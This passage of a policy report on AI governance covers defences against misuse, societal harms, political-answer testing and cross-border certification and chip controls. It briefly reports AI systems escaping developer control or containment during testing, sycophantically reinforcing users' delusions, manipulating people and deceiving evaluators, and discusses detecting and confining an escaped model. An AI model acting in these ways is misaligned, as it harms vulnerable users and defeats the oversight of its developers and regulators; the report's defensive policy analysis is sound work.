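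These benefits are a convincing reason to publish a model whose dangerous abilities are already widely available, because publishing it adds little risk. They are a much weaker reason to publish the first model with a new ability, because a mistake would be permanent and waiting a few months would harm users relatively little. If a government restricts an open-weight model, the Center for American Progress wants the same disclosure and court review as for any other model, and possibly a power for Congress to overrule the decision.

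### Defences that work against any model

Rescorla (2026) argues that preventing sophisticated users from misusing models is not practical. If that is right, some of the protection has to come from making attacks harder to carry out and easier to survive. The second half of Anthropic's framework lists many such measures, particularly against biological attacks and cyberattacks. A developer has an obvious interest in recommending defences that the public would mostly pay for, but many of these would also help against natural epidemics and ordinary criminals, so they are worth considering whatever the motive.

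**DNA synthesis screening** is a check at the point where a biological plan needs physical material. Someone who wants to build a virus from its genetic sequence usually has to order pieces of DNA. The seller can compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and, if one matches, check who the customer is. Anthropic wants to make this compulsory for sellers and for manufacturers of benchtop machines that let a laboratory make its own DNA. Its proposal would also cover sequences that are only predicted to be dangerous, because a model might design something that isn't on any list. An attacker could still evade screening by finding one seller that does not screen, or by splitting the order among several that do not compare their orders.

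**Disease surveillance** would limit the damage if someone released a pathogen anyway. Most medical tests check for one known disease, but "pathogen-agnostic" surveillance checks samples such as waste water for any unfamiliar genetic material that is becoming more common. Early warning is valuable because epidemics grow exponentially. If infections double every three days, an outbreak detected three weeks earlier is 128 (2⁷) times smaller. Officials could use the extra time to start work on a vaccine and hand out respirators, if these had been bought and stored years before.

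**Software repair** has the clearest bottleneck, as Glasswing showed. Anthropic wants the national cybersecurity agency to be able to handle 10 to 100 times as many reports as now, each within a week. It also proposes binding deadlines for operators of critical infrastructure to install patches, and engineers to help water utilities and small hospitals that cannot install them alone. Installing a patch matters as much as writing it, because attackers can study a published patch to find the flaw it fixes. The June executive order made a start by asking the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for flaws and the distribution of patches, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*. Money for volunteer maintainers would probably do the most good, since companies already fix their own code much faster than volunteers do. Anthropic's business customers,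 for example, used one of its public models to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

There is no comparable list of defences against loss of control. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says that resilience against it is "less developed" and needs much more work. It names only two promising directions: ways to detect and stop a model that has escaped its developer's control, and systems built in advance to confine it or switch it off. Some of the other defences would help. An escaped model would need computers to run on, so patching software would leave it fewer to take over, and data-centre operators could look for computing that no customer had paid for. But nobody has shown how to find every copy of a model that has spread across thousands of private machines.

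## Can certification and containment address societal risks?

Societal harms can occur without an attacker or an escaped copy of the model. Even if Harrow kept Tern on its own servers and every filter worked, Tern could still rank job applicants unfairly or draw a lonely teenager away from friends. How much a certificate can help with such a harm depends mainly on where the harm first becomes visible.

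| Risk | Where it first becomes visible | What fits best |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Partly in the model, mostly in a particular use | Audits of hiring, lending and housing tools |
| Harm to children and vulnerable users | Partly in the model, partly over months of use | Product tests, then monitoring and liability |
| Manipulation | Partly in the model, mostly in what its operator does with it | Bans on deceptive uses |
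| Concentration of power | Across the economy and government | Competition law and limits on government use |
| Job loss | Across the economy | Support for workers, and taxes |

### Discrimination

Harrow can test Tern for some kinds of discrimination before release by giving it thousands of pairs of job applications that are identical except for the applicant's name. If Tern scores the applications with women's names lower, the fault is in the model, and a certifier could fail it.

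A clean result doesn't settle the matter, because the effect also depends on how an employer uses the scores. Suppose Tern scores 1,000 men and 1,000 women. One employer interviews the best 1,000 applicants, 520 men and 480 women. Another interviews only the best 200, 130 men and 70 women. Auditors compare the two groups with a simple ratio:

impact ratio = share of women selected ÷ share of men selected

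The ratio is 0.92 for the first employer (48% ÷ 52%) and 0.54 for the second (7% ÷ 13%). Under a long-standing American rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 suggests discrimination, so the same scores would pass at the first employer and fail at the second.

A certificate should therefore cover the hiring tool, as Europe's postponed assessment for high-risk systems would, and somebody should check the results again at each employer. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Verma, Salha and colleagues, writing as student fellows at Dartmouth College, note that New York City already requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. They propose adding human oversight of final decisions and a right to an explanation or appeal. An appeal helps individual applicants, who cannot learn from a ratio between groups why they were rejected.

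### What the October lawsuits allege

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of eight US states filed separate but coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI. The main charge, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), is that the company called its products safe when they were harmful. The complaints allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. They also allege that OpenAI made users dependent through imitated emotion and sycophancy, a model's habit of telling people what they want to hear. Arizona calls ChatGPT "uniquely sycophantic", according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Arizona sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety concerns and consumer fraud*.

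No court had established any of this when the states sued. OpenAI says it has built protections for children and will keep improving them. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that all the incidents may predate August, when the company introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers.

In private lawsuits, plaintiffs allege harm that developed gradually. Two say that ChatGPT manipulated them over several months until they became psychotic, according to IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026). A third says that her former partner used OpenAI's GPT-4o intensively for months while it reinforced his delusions, then used it to write false psychological reports about her. She also claims that OpenAI flagged his account as a threat and that an employee restored it the next day, according to The Decoder's *Stalking victim sues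 OpenAI claiming ChatGPT fueled her ex-partner’s delusions*.

California's suit of 16 November, by contrast, concerns the Hugging Face break-in, a failure to contain a model during testing (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026).

### Could a test before release have caught these harms?

Tests could have caught some of them cheaply. Common Sense Media, an American child-safety group, tested the teenage version of ChatGPT after its launch. Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* reports that the group wrote 390 messages about mental health, and that three child psychiatrists judged 201 of them to call for a crisis response. The older ChatGPT gave a hotline number in 33% of those cases and the teenage version in 23%. A certifier that ran the same messages on both versions before the launch would have found the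 decline.

The new version had also improved in some ways. It refused sexual role-play, and the lead tester told KJZZ (*ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards*, 2026) that the substance of its answers in a crisis was generally better. A certifier would need a pass mark for each safeguard, since an average could hide the missing hotline numbers. Common Sense Media set a pass mark of 95%, which ChatGPT missed in three of five categories of harm, according to Mint's *Is ChatGPT safe for teens?*.

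One result is in dispute. Testers linked a dozen teenage accounts to parents' accounts and wrote about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders for up to an hour, but no parent received an alert. OpenAI replied that alerts can take a few hours to start working after accounts are linked. An official tester could settle this by repeating the test a day after linking the accounts.

| Alleged problem | Could a test before release catch it? |
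|---|---|
| No referral to help in a crisis | Yes, with a few hundred messages |
| No alert to parents | Yes, with linked test accounts |
| Dangerous medical advice | Common errors, but not rare ones |
| Sycophancy | Yes, as a general tendency |
| Delusions reinforced over months | Partly, with long simulated conversations |
| Emotional dependence | Hardly, because it develops in the user |
| An employee who restores a flagged account | No |

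Long conversations need separate tests. In 2025, Common Sense Media and a Stanford laboratory found that four leading chatbots did fairly well in brief exchanges about mental health, but that their performance "degraded dramatically" in longer ones, according to Futurism's *Report Finds That Leading Chatbots Are a Disaster for Teens*. At 50 messages a day, a person sends about 6,000 in four months. A simulated user could send that many within days and show whether the model starts to endorse a delusion.

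A simulated user cannot become dependent on a chatbot, so measuring dependence takes a trial with real people. The trial would need to assign people to the chatbot at random, because people who are already unwell may use it more. A six-month trial would outlast many models. The worst cases may be among unusually heavy users. OpenAI says that less than 2% of teenage users spend more than three hours in a row on ChatGPT, but that could still be almost 20,000 in every million.

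Florida, which sued OpenAI in June, claims that GPT-4o's safety evaluation took one week when it needed months, according to Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*. If that is true, a compulsory test could have prevented the rush. But testing the model with single questions for more weeks would still have revealed little about the effects of months of use.

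A modest product test before launch, followed by duties that last as long as the product, therefore suits chatbots best. Developers should have to look for signs of dependence and delusion in users, act on warnings about particular users, and let outside researchers check the results. Lawsuits can compensate victims and force changes, but often late. In August 2026, Meta agreed to stronger child-safety measures in an $18 billion settlement, years after teenagers started using its platforms.

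### Manipulation and concentrated power

A certifier can test how persuasive Tern is by comparing people who have discussed an issue with it and people who have not, but small effects are hard to detect. The trial would need about 39,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of one percentage point on an evenly divided question. The same shift would move 100,000 votes in an electorate of 10 million.

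Persuasion can also do good. Tern could use the same ability to talk someone into voting for a liar or into seeing a doctor. The harm depends on who is using Tern, for what purpose, and whether they deceive anyone, so a rule on use fits better than a test before release. The EU's AI Act, for example, bans certain manipulative systems that cause significant harm. Testing before release is still useful for finding a model that manipulates people without instructions.

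Concentration of power is even harder to find in a model. The eight states say that ChatGPT has nearly half of the American chatbot market, which a certifier could not learn by examining the model's weights. A certifier could look for hidden instructions that make a model favour its developer or a political leader, but that covers only a small part of the problem. Competition authorities can block mergers, and legislatures can limit how the police and the army use AI.

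Containment can even worsen the concentration of power, because staged access gives selected companies abilities that their competitors lack. OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki, have written that "the safer future is one where power is broadly distributed", a view that favours wide release. That view also suits OpenAI's business of selling access to its models, and it is a weak argument for releasing a model that could help someone build a biological weapon.

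### How China tests political answers

China's pre-launch tests already cover societal harms. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which Digital Policy Alert has published in translation, require content to follow "core socialist values" and forbid content that subverts state power. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard in force since November 2025, sets out the detailed criteria and lists 31 risks in five categories.

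| Category | Examples |
|---|---|
| Violations of core socialist values | Subversion, damage to the country's image, terrorism, obscenity |
| Discrimination | Bias by ethnicity, belief, sex, age or health |
| Commercial violations | Copyright infringement, disclosure of trade secrets |
| Violations of people's rights | Harm to privacy, reputation or mental health |
| Unsuitability for sensitive services | Inaccurate answers in medical services |

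Most of the last four categories would be uncontroversial in Europe or the United States. The standard is formally only a recommendation, according to ChinaTalk's *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, but Tech Jack Solutions explains that such standards become mandatory in practice when the regulator relies on them.

China's filing procedure requires 90% acceptable answers and 95% correct refusals. Testers ask the model at least 300 questions that it should refuse, drawn from a bank of at least 500. The provider must also manually review 4,000 items of its training data and automatically scan a 10% sample, and more than 98% of that sample must comply. Since the 90% mark applies to all the answers together, a service could fail every question on a subject that makes up 5% of the test questions and still pass.

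Chinese officials test how models respond to questions about politics and President Xi Jinping, Euronews (2024) reported, and China's most popular chatbots decline to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. A service cannot refuse every political question, because the criteria include how to answer questions about China's history and political system, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The test therefore influences the model's answers as well as its refusals.

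### The American order on neutrality

In July 2025, President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It requires federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of the dogma it opposes.

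The American order is much weaker than the Chinese rules. It has no numerical pass mark, and a developer can comply largely by disclosing the model's instructions and evaluations. A company that refuses loses federal contracts but can still sell to everyone else. A government also has a legitimate interest in the quality of what it buys. But developers may not want to maintain a separate model for the government, so a condition on federal purchases could change the answers everyone gets.

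Both systems show how a safety certificate can become control over speech. Whoever decides which answers to political questions are acceptable is choosing what millions of users will read. Developers then restrict more than the test requires, to be sure of passing. If Harrow needs 90% to launch Tern, it will probably aim for 97% and make Tern refuse related subjects too. A well-meant test for misinformation or manipulation could have the same effect, because a later government can change the questions without changing the law.

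A fairer test would give Tern the same request with the political parties swapped and compare the refusals. This wouldn't require an official list of correct opinions. But it wouldn't work where one party is factually wrong, because a truthful model should treat the two requests differently. So a certificate required for release shouldn't depend on a model's political answers.

### Should certification stay narrow?

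The leading American proposals avoid this danger by covering only catastrophes. Anthropic would limit its framework to biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated AI research that makes those three worse. It wants federal law to leave child safety and consumer protection to the states. The American state bills that CSIS compared are similarly narrow. The EU covers large-scale manipulation and violations of rights as well as catastrophes.

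The case for a narrow certificate is mainly practical. People of every political opinion want to prevent an engineered epidemic, so testers don't have to take sides. Testers need to examine only a few developers, and a body as small as CAISI could not also judge every chatbot's effect on loneliness. Limited criteria also give officials fewer pretexts for favouring an ally or punishing a critic.

The argument for broader review is that serious harm can be spread across many separate incidents. If a chatbot contributed to one death a month, the total would take more than four years to pass California's threshold of 50 deaths. Even then, the law would not count these deaths, because the threshold applies only to single incidents. A developer could also advertise a biological safety certificate to parents, who might assume it means the model is safe for their children.

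Verma and colleagues propose a broad system, a federal agency that would certify AI before deployment in three tiers:

- Consumer chatbots and writing assistants would mainly have to disclose what they do and their known limits.
- Tools that affect jobs, loans or housing would need bias tests and yearly independent audits.
- Systems that could threaten life or basic rights, such as medical diagnosis and predictive policing, would go before a board with experts in engineering, medicine, law, ethics and civil rights.

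A mixed board could notice problems that engineers would miss, such as tired doctors placing too much trust in a diagnostic tool that works well in tests. The tiers are less convincing. The proposal puts chatbots in the lightest tier on the grounds that users can notice mistakes, but the lawsuits describe people who became less and less able to do so. The proposal would also have both chambers of Congress confirm the board's members, although the Constitution gives that role to the Senate alone. A board that judges "societal" and "ethical" effects would also have wide discretion over speech.

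The argument for a narrow scope is stronger for the power to block general-purpose models, because a mistaken or abusive block affects every use of a model at once. But that is a poor reason to leave other harms unregulated. Legislators can set separate standards for hiring tools and children's chatbots, with specific, observable requirements like Europe's new rule on fake intimate images. A narrow certificate should state plainly which harms it doesn't cover.

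### Why job loss needs other policies

A safety test can favor the model that would eliminate more jobs. Suppose one model makes a mistake in one of every ten invoices and another in one of every ten thousand. An employer using the first still needs clerks to check its work, while one using the second may need hardly any. The second model is safer by any ordinary standard, and a certificate would give cautious employers more confidence to replace people with it.

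Containment is also poorly suited to preventing job losses. Staged access could delay them by a few months, but a government that kept a reliable model off the market to protect clerks' jobs would also withhold it from hospitals and small businesses. Employers could also switch to another model that does the same work.

Anthropic deals with the subject in a separate Economic Policy Framework, which concerns how to prepare workers and share AI's financial benefits broadly. The wider debate includes several specific policies:

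- **Retraining grants** pay for workers to learn another occupation. They help little if AI soon takes over that occupation too.
- **Wage insurance** replaces part of the lost income when someone takes a worse-paid job. If a translator who earned $60,000 finds work at $44,000, insurance that covers half the difference pays $8,000 a year. It does nothing for people who find no job.
- **Longer unemployment benefits** help those people, at a cost that rises quickly if job losses are widespread.
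- **Taxes on AI use or profits** could pay for the other measures. A tax on use would also slow adoption, including where AI helps workers instead of replacing them.
- **A public investment fund** could own shares in AI companies and pay dividends to everyone. It would need years to grow, so it suits a gradual change better than a sudden one.

Governments also need better data to choose among these policies. A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced in November 2025 would require large companies to report layoffs caused by AI to the Labor Department. But employers may not know whether AI caused a layoff, and the reports would miss companies that stop hiring instead of laying people off. Officials would therefore also need to track job advertisements and wages in the occupations most exposed to AI.

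## How can a country keep control over models that cross borders?

Foreign developers supply most of the AI models that a country's citizens use, which creates two problems for its government. The government may want to keep out a foreign model it considers dangerous, and it may rely on a foreign model that another government can cut off. Solving one problem can make the other worse. If Brazil sets strict conditions for selling Tern, Harrow may leave the Brazilian market. If Harrow publishes Tern's weights, Brazil can keep a copy that nobody can take away, but criminal groups can keep copies too.

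### What the June shutdown meant for other countries

When Anthropic switched off its two best models in June 2026, businesses and government users in allied countries lost them without warning and usually without any remedy under their contracts, as Woodward and Rogoyski recount in *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). Customers who had bought the models through a large cloud company lost them too, because the government order applied to Anthropic and the models disappeared from every platform at once. Companies had planned for suppliers that fail, but not for a healthy supplier whose government forbids it to serve foreigners. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight.

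Nearly every country faces this risk. The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run frontier AI, according to a CNAS index that Woodward and Rogoyski cite, and all fifty top-ranked models come from those two countries.

Woodward and Rogoyski expect governments to reuse a power once they have shown that they can, though they accept that they are generalising from a single case. That episode could be an aberration, since it lasted less than three weeks and American developers earn more and more revenue abroad. However, the history of satellite navigation supports their expectation. The United States stopped degrading the civilian GPS signal in 2000 but kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis, and Europe paid for its own system, Galileo, despite its long alliance with Washington.

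### Why few countries can train a frontier model

The cost of a frontier model's final training run has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, and if that trend continues, a single run will cost more than $1 billion by 2027. A cluster of 100,000 chips costs $3–5 billion and needs 130–180 megawatts of power. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer, the centrepiece of its public AI programme, draws about 5 megawatts.

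Catching up with an old model is much cheaper than matching the newest one. The computation needed for a given ability halves roughly every eight months. Suppose a frontier training run costs $1 billion today. In two years, after three halvings, a country could reach the same ability for about $125 million. But if frontier costs kept growing at the recent rate, a new frontier run would by then cost about $12 billion. The country could use its model to sort security alerts or review code, but it might have to defend its hospitals against attackers who have a much better one.

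Even very rich governments still depend on foreign chips. The United Arab Emirates has reportedly committed about $148 billion to AI at home and abroad since early 2024, but it still relies on American chips and accepted limits on its cooperation with China to get them. The European Union plans four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 imported processors each, while one American site, xAI's Colossus 2, already has about 550,000.

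### What can a country without a frontier developer do?

Tanner and colleagues recommend "managed interdependence", in which a country accepts that it will depend on others and tries to reduce the worst risks. They suggest four questions about each layer of the supply chain, from minerals to applications:

- Would a disruption here hold up everything else?
- Can the government improve its position within three to five years?
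- Are there real alternatives to the current supplier?
- If not, can contracts, diversification or technical design reduce the exposure?

For advanced chips, Brazil would have to answer yes to the first question and no to the next two. It cannot build a leading chip factory in five years, so it should buy from several sources where it can and use software that runs on different chips. It has much more freedom in hosting and applications.

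This advice also suits some of the companies that fund its publishers. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft give money to the Brookings Institution and would lose business if countries built everything themselves. But Woodward and Rogoyski, who had no funding from outside their university, reach much the same conclusion. The table uses their rough cost estimates where they give any.

| Option | Cost | What it helps with | What it does not protect against |
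|---|---|---|---|
| Train a frontier model | Billions of dollars, rising every year | Independence from foreign developers | A cut-off of imported chips |
| Adapt an open-weight model | Less than $10 million per model | Languages and subjects that foreign companies neglect | Faults inherited from the original model |
| Host a model at home | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Continued service after a foreign shutdown | Falling behind, if developers stop publishing new weights |
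| Use several suppliers | Extra contracts and engineering | The failure of one company, or an order against it | An order that covers all of them |
| Run a testing institute | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Deciding which models to trust | A developer that refuses access |
| Set conditions for market access | Mainly legal and inspection staff | Keeping untested products out of ordinary use | Downloaded weights, and a supplier that leaves |

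To host a model locally, a country needs enough hardware to run it as well as a stored copy of the weights. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, has 2.8 trillion parameters, and its developer, Moonshot, recommends running it on at least 64 chips. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise governments to buy enough hardware to run the models they store and to practise switching to them. This fallback would also be weaker than the best closed models. In joint British and American tests, Kimi K3 could not use any of 41 recent flaws in a browser component to run its own code, while the best closed models did so with about 20.

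The operator's nationality matters as well as the building's location. In the Emirates, a local company, G42, owns the infrastructure in a partnership with Microsoft, but Microsoft runs it and makes many of the compliance and security decisions. An American order to Microsoft could therefore take effect in Abu Dhabi.

Two suppliers offer little protection if both are American. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest choosing suppliers in different producing countries and adding an open-weight model as a fallback. For most countries that means one American and one Chinese supplier, which may cause trouble with the US government. A government can also negotiate for guaranteed access, with published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation and exemptions for allies. This guarantee is worth having, although the example of GPS suggests that allies will never fully trust it.

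A country with a limited budget should probably start with a testing institute and modest local hosting. The institute's staff can judge both whether to admit Tern and whether the fallback is good enough. Woodward and Rogoyski add that ordinary security, such as patching software promptly, almost certainly buys more protection today than the same money spent on training a model.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

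Few countries have the resources to examine every foreign model thoroughly, so they have a reason to share the work. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes jurisdictional certification, in which an international body certifies countries' regulation and national regulators oversee the companies.

1. Member states agree on minimum standards within a new International AI Organization. For example, every member might need a regulator that can inspect developers and withdraw a model.
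2. Canada writes these standards into its own law, and a Canadian agency examines Harrow and Tern.
3. The international body audits the Canadian agency. It would presumably check the law, the agency's staff and a sample of its decisions.
4. If the agency passes, the body certifies Canada.
5. France and Brazil ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. They can also stop exporting specialised chips to those countries.
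6. If Canada stops enforcing the standards, it loses its certificate, and Harrow loses its foreign customers even if Tern has not changed.

Countries could be required to impose the trade restrictions in order to be certified. Normally, each country is tempted to leave the enforcement of an international rule to others. Under this requirement, a country that kept trading with an uncertified partner would risk losing its own certificate, so members could avoid enforcing the rules only by acting together. Trager and colleagues also cite research that found that treaties linked to trade are much more likely to achieve their aims.

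Auditors would check whether Canada's regulator notices when models change, so Brazil would no longer have to trust it blindly. Harrow would show its secrets only to Canadian officials. A small country without experts could ask the international body to monitor companies for it. But the scheme excludes AI that governments build for their armies and intelligence services, which could include some of the most dangerous systems.

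### Lessons from aircraft, ships and banks

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, audits how well each country oversees aviation and publishes the results. Only its member countries can ground an airline. The American FAA separately assesses countries against ICAO's standards, and in 2021 it downgraded Mexico. Mexican airlines could not add routes to the United States until Mexico regained its rating in 2023. This is the best evidence for the proposal, because a trade penalty put pressure on a large neighbour without anyone inspecting every Mexican aircraft.

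Shipping also has an international audit, but owners can register their ships in countries they have little connection with, such as Panama or Liberia. Ports therefore do much of the enforcement, by detaining unsafe ships or refusing them entry. An AI developer could similarly move to a lenient country, but its model could reach other countries without passing through a checkpoint like a port.

Financial regulation is the closest match, since money also crosses borders electronically. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, checks whether countries have the necessary laws and whether authorities apply them effectively. A bad result makes foreign banks wary of customers from that country. The G7 countries founded the task force in 1989, and about 200 jurisdictions have since agreed to follow its standards, so a system like this can start small. For AI,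 cloud companies and payment firms could do the job that banks do for money, but only for models that customers rent, because someone who downloads open weights for free may need neither a cloud company nor a payment firm.

The proposed import ban is also much harder to apply than a ban on flights. A Brazilian customs officer can see where a plane comes from, but not whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design a pump. Timber certifiers handle a similar problem by tracking wood through every stage of the supply chain. Doing this for every product made with the help of AI would be unworkable, so the ban should cover only AI models and services.

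Membership is a greater obstacle. If the United States and China stayed out, members would have to ban all fifty leading models or make an exception that defeated the purpose. At a summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, President Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Trager and colleagues suggest that a small group of countries could begin. The group could usefully share tests and audits, but unless it included the United States or China, its trade threat would mostly hurt its own members.

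### Mutual recognition or international inspectors?

Mutual recognition would need no new organisation. Canada and Brazil would agree on test methods, let their testers review each other's work, and accept each other's results. Trager and colleagues describe a similar system for electrical equipment, in which testing bodies review one another and countries may not repeat the tests. The ban on repeat tests prevents governments from using them to harass foreign companies, but it would be too strict for AI, because one institute may have spent less time attacking a model than another would.

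Brazil should in any case keep the right to suspend a model in an emergency. After the second Boeing 737 MAX crash in March 2019, China grounded the aircraft two days before the United States, which had certified it. A country that had promised to accept the American finding in all circumstances would have had to let the aircraft keep flying.

International inspectors would go further than either system. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends its own inspectors to nuclear sites and can report violations to the UN Security Council. An AI inspectorate could visit Harrow's offices and the Norwegian data centre without relying on Canadian officials.

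| Arrangement | What Canada gives up | What outsiders need to see |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual recognition | Routine retesting of foreign models | Test methods, results and notice of later changes |
| Jurisdictional certification | Freedom to regulate below the minimum or trade freely with uncertified countries | Laws, budgets, staff and a sample of case files |
| International inspectorate | Sole control over who inspects its developers | Chip inventories, power use, training records and probably the model itself |

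Inspectors would have a fair chance of finding a secret frontier training run, because a cluster that draws more than 100 megawatts is hard to hide. They would be much less likely to find a small run that adds a dangerous ability to an existing model. They would have to test a model to learn what it can do, but they could run the tests on the developer's own computers so that the weights never leave the building.

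States would worry that international inspectors might spy on them. Trager and colleagues note that some countries are believed to have used the IAEA to learn nuclear secrets. An inspector who understands AI well enough to catch a cheat could also recognise a valuable training method. Trager and colleagues prefer national regulators partly for this reason. But a national regulator may protect its own industry, and an international auditor who reads only the files the regulator hands over might never find out. A reasonable compromise would let the international auditors choose a few developers at random and watch the national regulator inspect them.

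Mutual recognition is the most realistic first step, since the British and American institutes have already tested Kimi K3 together. An inspectorate would be worth the political difficulty only if countries agreed to ban or limit some kinds of training, because each would then need proof that the others were complying.

### Chips as a means of enforcement

Governments can stop a shipment of chips much more easily than they can trace a model, and very few companies make the most advanced chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* therefore proposes letting countries import advanced chips only if an international agency has certified their regulation. Current American export controls aim instead to keep advanced computing away from China.

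Chinese companies had got around these controls by renting chips in other countries. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of American AI chips after the United States restricted sales to China, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). In November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security responded with a rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the data centre will provide a large amount of computing to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.

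The limit is 12 million points of "total processing performance", a score that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Nvidia's H200 chip scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 of these chips. Together they can perform about 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations per second at the usual precision. If a training run used 40% of that speed, a model like Kimi K2 would take

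3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP ÷ (0.4 × 7.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second) = 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days.

A Chinese developer could therefore train a model of that size in four months without anyone needing a licence under this rule. Training a model with ten times as much computation would take more than three years. So the rule could slow Chinese developers' largest training runs abroad, but it would do little to stop distillation or further training of existing models.

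The rule also reduces other countries' control over their own data centres. Suppose the Norwegian data centre that trained Tern wants to rent 800 of its 2,000 American chips to a Chinese company. It would need permission from Washington, even if it had installed the chips years ago and Norwegian law allowed the deal. Data centres must also check who owns their customers. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that if a data centre doesn't provide enough information, its chip supplier must treat this as a warning sign and resolve it before going ahead. Data centres that already provided computing covered by the rule have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or risk losing future supplies.

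Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now also need licences for most imports of advanced chips, unless the buyer is American. The bureau threatens import restrictions and other consequences for countries that tolerate evasion. The Emirates have cooperated with Washington but now need licences too, except for deals that involve only preapproved companies, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

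The rule, like the June letter, could fail in court because existing law may not cover remote access. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls it a significant exception to the bureau's earlier advice on cloud computing, and adds that the bureau had supported the Remote Access Security Act. The bureau now claims that renting chips to Chinese companies in this way has been illegal since 2023, although some companies did it openly.

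The same rule deleted the export category for model weights, which the Biden administration created in January 2025 and nobody ever enforced. The department can still send a developer an individual letter, as it did in June. But foreign customers have lost the only written threshold, 10²⁶ FLOP, that they might have used to judge which models' weights were likely to face restrictions.

### Could an American standard bind a Chinese developer?

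Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. The British and American institutes published their assessment of the model on 23 July. Even if they had found that it could shut down a power grid, neither could have ordered Moonshot to keep the weights private. The standards body that Hassabis proposes could have kept Kimi K3 out of American products, but it could not have stopped Moonshot from publishing the weights in China.

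An American standard could still affect Chinese developers that want American customers, cloud services or chips. Cloud companies are the most promising place to apply it, because few users can run a model that needs 64 chips on their own. The United States could require American hosts to test such a model, add filters and keep records. In July, the Little Tech Association, writing for 179 founders and companies, accepted proportionate safeguards for hosting but opposed restrictions on publication itself. It distinguished a service run from China, which could spy on its users or shut down, from public weights that an American company runs on its own machines. That distinction is sound for spying and shutdowns, but without safeguards, a model that can help with hacking or biological weapons is just as dangerous on an American computer.

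A complete American ban on Chinese open-weight models would be costly and easy to evade. The association cites a survey of start-up founders in which nearly half of the companies ran most of their AI work on open-weight models, though some of those models may not have been Chinese. Criminals would download the weights elsewhere. Allies that rely on Chinese models in case Washington cuts off American ones might also find that it could cut off both.

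Only the Chinese government can reliably stop a Chinese developer from publishing weights. Its mandatory filing procedure applies to services for the public in mainland China, so it may not cover a model that a company publishes only for download. China's voluntary AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 covers more of the relevant risks. It lists models that deceive evaluators, break out of test environments or improve themselves, according to the analyst Poe Zhao in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*. It also recommends safety checks during training but gives outside evaluators no right of access. Only five of China's ten leading developers reported any safety test results with a release over the past year, according to figures from the research group Concordia AI in The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China*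 (2026).

China would probably reject a standard written in Washington. The Korea Times reports that President Xi Jinping said in July that the world must "ensure that AI is always under human control", but also objected to "overstretching the national security concept". A social media account linked to China's state broadcaster has warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain the country's technological rise. China has proposed its own World AI Cooperation Organization and supports two United Nations initiatives.

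Jurisdictional certification would avoid some of these objections, because Chinese officials would examine Chinese companies and China would help write the minimum standards. China and the United States would both still have to let foreign auditors check their regulators, and the standards would have to cover the publication of weights.

American chip controls give China little reason to agree. They depend on where a company has its headquarters, so a Chinese developer with excellent safety practices faces the same limits as a reckless one. To use chips as a reward for good regulation, the United States would have to sell more of them to China once it was certified, which would conflict with the American aim of staying ahead. The United States has allowed some sales, and since January 2026 it has considered licences for Nvidia's H200 case by case, on conditions that include independent testing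 and safeguards against remote access, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). But Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China was ordering few of these chips while it tried to build its own, as The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports. Bessent thinks Chinese chips are probably many years behind. If they catch up, access to American chips will be a much weaker incentive. China can also retaliate, as it did in 2025 when it restricted rare earth exports in response to American tariffs.

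### What the two governments agreed in 2026

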